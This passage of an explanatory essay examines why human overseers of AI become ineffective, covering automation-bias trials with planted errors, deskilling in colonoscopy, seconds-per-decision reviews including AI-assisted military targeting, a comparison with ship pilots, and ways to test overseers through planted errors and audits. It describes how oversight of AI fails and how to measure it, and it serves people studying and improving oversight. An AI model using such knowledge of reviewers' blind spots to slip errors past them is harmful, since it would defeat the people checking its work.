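### Trained doctors and wrong advice

A less encouraging trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

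Doctors who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong AI advice. It may have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would do better with no advice.

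An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

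The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, on a scale whose neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart. That may be why they resisted wrong suggestions less well than the clinicians who only had to say whether a ligament was torn. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the experts gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o did, but overseers may catch a smaller share of them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs. As an invented example, suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its overseer catches 67, so 33 get through. A better model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and the overseer, who now expects none, catches 2. Patients are much safer because only 8 errors get through, but the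 overseer's role has become nearly ceremonial, even though the overseer may be no lazier than anyone else would be.

### Losing the skill to check

An overseer may also lose the ability to do the task without help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to point out growths in the bowel. The date of an examination determined whether the AI was used, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after.

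The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

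The study does not prove that the AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences may have remained. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less skilled. If so, a few weeks without AI might restore their performance, but nobody tested this.

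Another study, described in the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already finding adenomas in at least 25% of examinations. The Polish doctors' average had also been above 25%, so poor initial skill does not explain the different results. Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, and the study covered only one centre. Skill loss is therefore an unproven risk that hospitals should measure.

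Even if the Polish result is right, clinics may still have good reason to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the AI on and lose 6 with it off, a clinic finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the AI in at least 43% of examinations. The gain may be overstated if the doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without AI. The loss of skill also matters more for oversight than for detection, because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided is less likely to notice when the AI has missed one.

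### Seconds per decision

Some overseers have very little time to check anything.

| Task | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| Refusing a payment request at Cigna, as ProPublica reported | 1.2 seconds |
| Diagnosing a knee scan with AI help | 9.4 seconds |
| Checking an exam answer that AI had marked | 15 seconds |
| Reviewing 1,000 military targets in 24 hours, one after another | 86 seconds |
| Diagnosing a written case in the ChatGPT trial | 12.5 minutes |

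According to a disputed figure, Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a patient's file, which is too little time to read one. If that figure is even roughly right, they spent about an eighth of the time that clinicians needed to answer one question about one knee.

The exam figure comes from workshops in which Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it requires knowing where the AI tends to go wrong.

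The military figure comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that rate, a single reviewer taking the targets in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. The real reviews may have been much longer. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war.

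The worst known error of that campaign was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the role of AI in it is also disputed. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

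If outdated intelligence was the cause, extra time would not have helped a reviewer who had only the same outdated record. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues more generally that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in fast, irreversible decisions. He proposes that commanders decide in advance how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing. Both jobs are useful, but operators may not see a pattern of errors until several strikes have gone wrong. A recent photograph of each target would give the reviewer something new to check, if there was time to look at it.

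Time alone is not enough, however. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each case, and wrong advice still misled them.

### Where an overseer's job resembles a pilot's

Pilots have several advantages that many AI overseers lack, but the differences depend on how people use the AI.

| What helps a pilot | AI uses that resemble pilotage | AI uses that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, not just reviewing | A programmer who directs a coding assistant step by step | An official who approves finished welfare decisions |
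| Knowing something the crew does not | A child-welfare worker who has spoken to the caller | An officer who compares the same two faces as the software |
| Handling one ship at a time | A doctor performing a colonoscopy | An insurance doctor with thousands of refusals to approve |
| Regular practice | A radiologist who reads some scans without AI | A safety driver in a car that nearly always drives itself |
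| Seeing a wrong heading soon | An engineer whose new code fails its tests | A recruiter who never hears of a rejected applicant again |

Steering gives a person more chances to notice trouble. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish between people who can only stop a machine, people who make one choice at the end, and people who exchange information with it throughout. A pilot giving helm orders belongs to the third group. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this third arrangement has the greatest potential for safety but makes it harder to establish who was responsible for what. Steering does not protect every skill, since the Polish doctors steered the instrument themselves throughout and still found fewer growths once they had become used to the AI. As coding assistants work alone for longer, programmers too are becoming reviewers of finished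 work.

A pilot's local knowledge is probably the most valuable of the five advantages, because it lets the pilot catch errors that look reasonable to the crew. But even pilots can lose this advantage. On the Rosco Poplar, the pilot's portable unit repeated the ship's false position, so comparing the two screens could not reveal the error. Many AI overseers are in that situation every day, because they see only the information that the system used. Employers could often change this cheaply, for example by letting a loan officer telephone the applicant.

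A pilot can give one ship full attention, but a person who supervises a dozen AI agents is more like the master ashore who oversees several autonomous ships and may be unable to deal with two alarms at once. A reviewer with a queue can take cases one at a time, but when the queue is long, stopping to think about one case delays many others.

Pilots on the Queensland coast averaged fewer than 60 passages a year, but each passage gave them many hours of practice at piloting. By contrast, someone who approves 200 AI-written reports a day gets plenty of practice at approving, which is a different skill from writing reports, and may never write one.

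Quick feedback helps pilots correct mistakes and learn from them. Even the Rosco Poplar's pilot noticed the false position soon enough to turn the ship. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it, so the reviewer cannot learn from the mistake. Some uses of AI give quick feedback on only some kinds of error. In AI-written code, for example, a crash is obvious at once, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

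### How to find a ceremonial overseer

Training records do not show whether an overseer catches errors, so someone has to test the overseer. Testing people who oversee AI is much easier than testing ship pilots. A port cannot steer real ships towards rocks to see whether the pilots react, but a bank can slip false credit reports into its reviewers' work and correct them before they affect anyone.

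Planting errors is the most direct test of oversight. In the trial in Pakistan and the mammogram experiment, it revealed failures that would otherwise have been hard to see. It can also quickly expose a completely ceremonial overseer. Someone who catches half of all errors has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing ten in a row, so an overseer who misses ten planted errors of reasonable difficulty raises serious doubts.

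Measuring how reliably a competent overseer catches errors takes longer. If a reviewer sees 200 cases a day and one in every hundred contains a planted error, the reviewer will see 50 planted errors in five weeks. If the reviewer catches 40 of them, the true catch rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. The test takes about 1% of the reviewer's time, plus the work of designing realistic errors and removing them afterwards.

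Planting errors also changes how the reviewer works. If the AI's real error rate is 1 in 1,000, adding one planted error per hundred cases means the reviewer meets eleven errors where there used to be one. This probably makes the reviewer more alert, which is good, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The employer should not be the only one choosing the planted errors, since it could pick easy ones, much as Queensland's check pilots passed their colleagues.

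Another method is to have overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the knee study, comparing each clinician's answers with and without AI identified the 132 diagnoses in which the AI had misled the clinician. An employer could look for reviewers who abandon their own answer nearly every time the AI disagrees. That pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, because the AI may be right. Somebody therefore has to establish the correct answer in at least a sample of the disagreements.

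This method takes more time. Clinicians took 14 seconds to read a knee scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it, so requiring an independent reading of every scan would cancel the time saved. Requiring it for one scan in twenty would add about 0.7 seconds per scan on average, or 7%. It would also give the clinicians some practice without AI.

It is less clear whether judging first also makes people rely less on AI. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that they mostly recommended remedies for bias without assessing how well the remedies worked, though it does cite an experiment on making people think before they accept an AI's advice. For now, there is a stronger case for using independent judgement to test overseers than for using it to reduce over-reliance.

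Employers can audit the outputs that overseers accepted as well as the ones they changed. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot study of 100 hospital admissions in which AI drafted summaries of patients' stays. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more mistakes in the AI's drafts, so judging quality by the number of edits would have been misleading.

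A high number of overrides can be misleading too. The American judges in Green's survey often overruled the software, but frequently made the decisions worse. An employer that set a quota for overrides might therefore get more of them without getting better decisions.

Auditing accepted outputs takes a lot of time because most of them are correct. If 2% are wrong, an auditor needs to examine about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, that takes 25 hours of an expert's time. Sampling more heavily where the AI's confidence was low would reduce the time needed, but would miss the errors it made confidently. The auditor should work without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

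Someone who can change the job needs to see the results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who correct single outputs and those who look at results over time and can redesign the system or the work around it. A reviewer who misses a planted error that colleagues catch may need training, but if nearly everyone misses it, the reviewers probably have too little time or information, and replacing them would not help.
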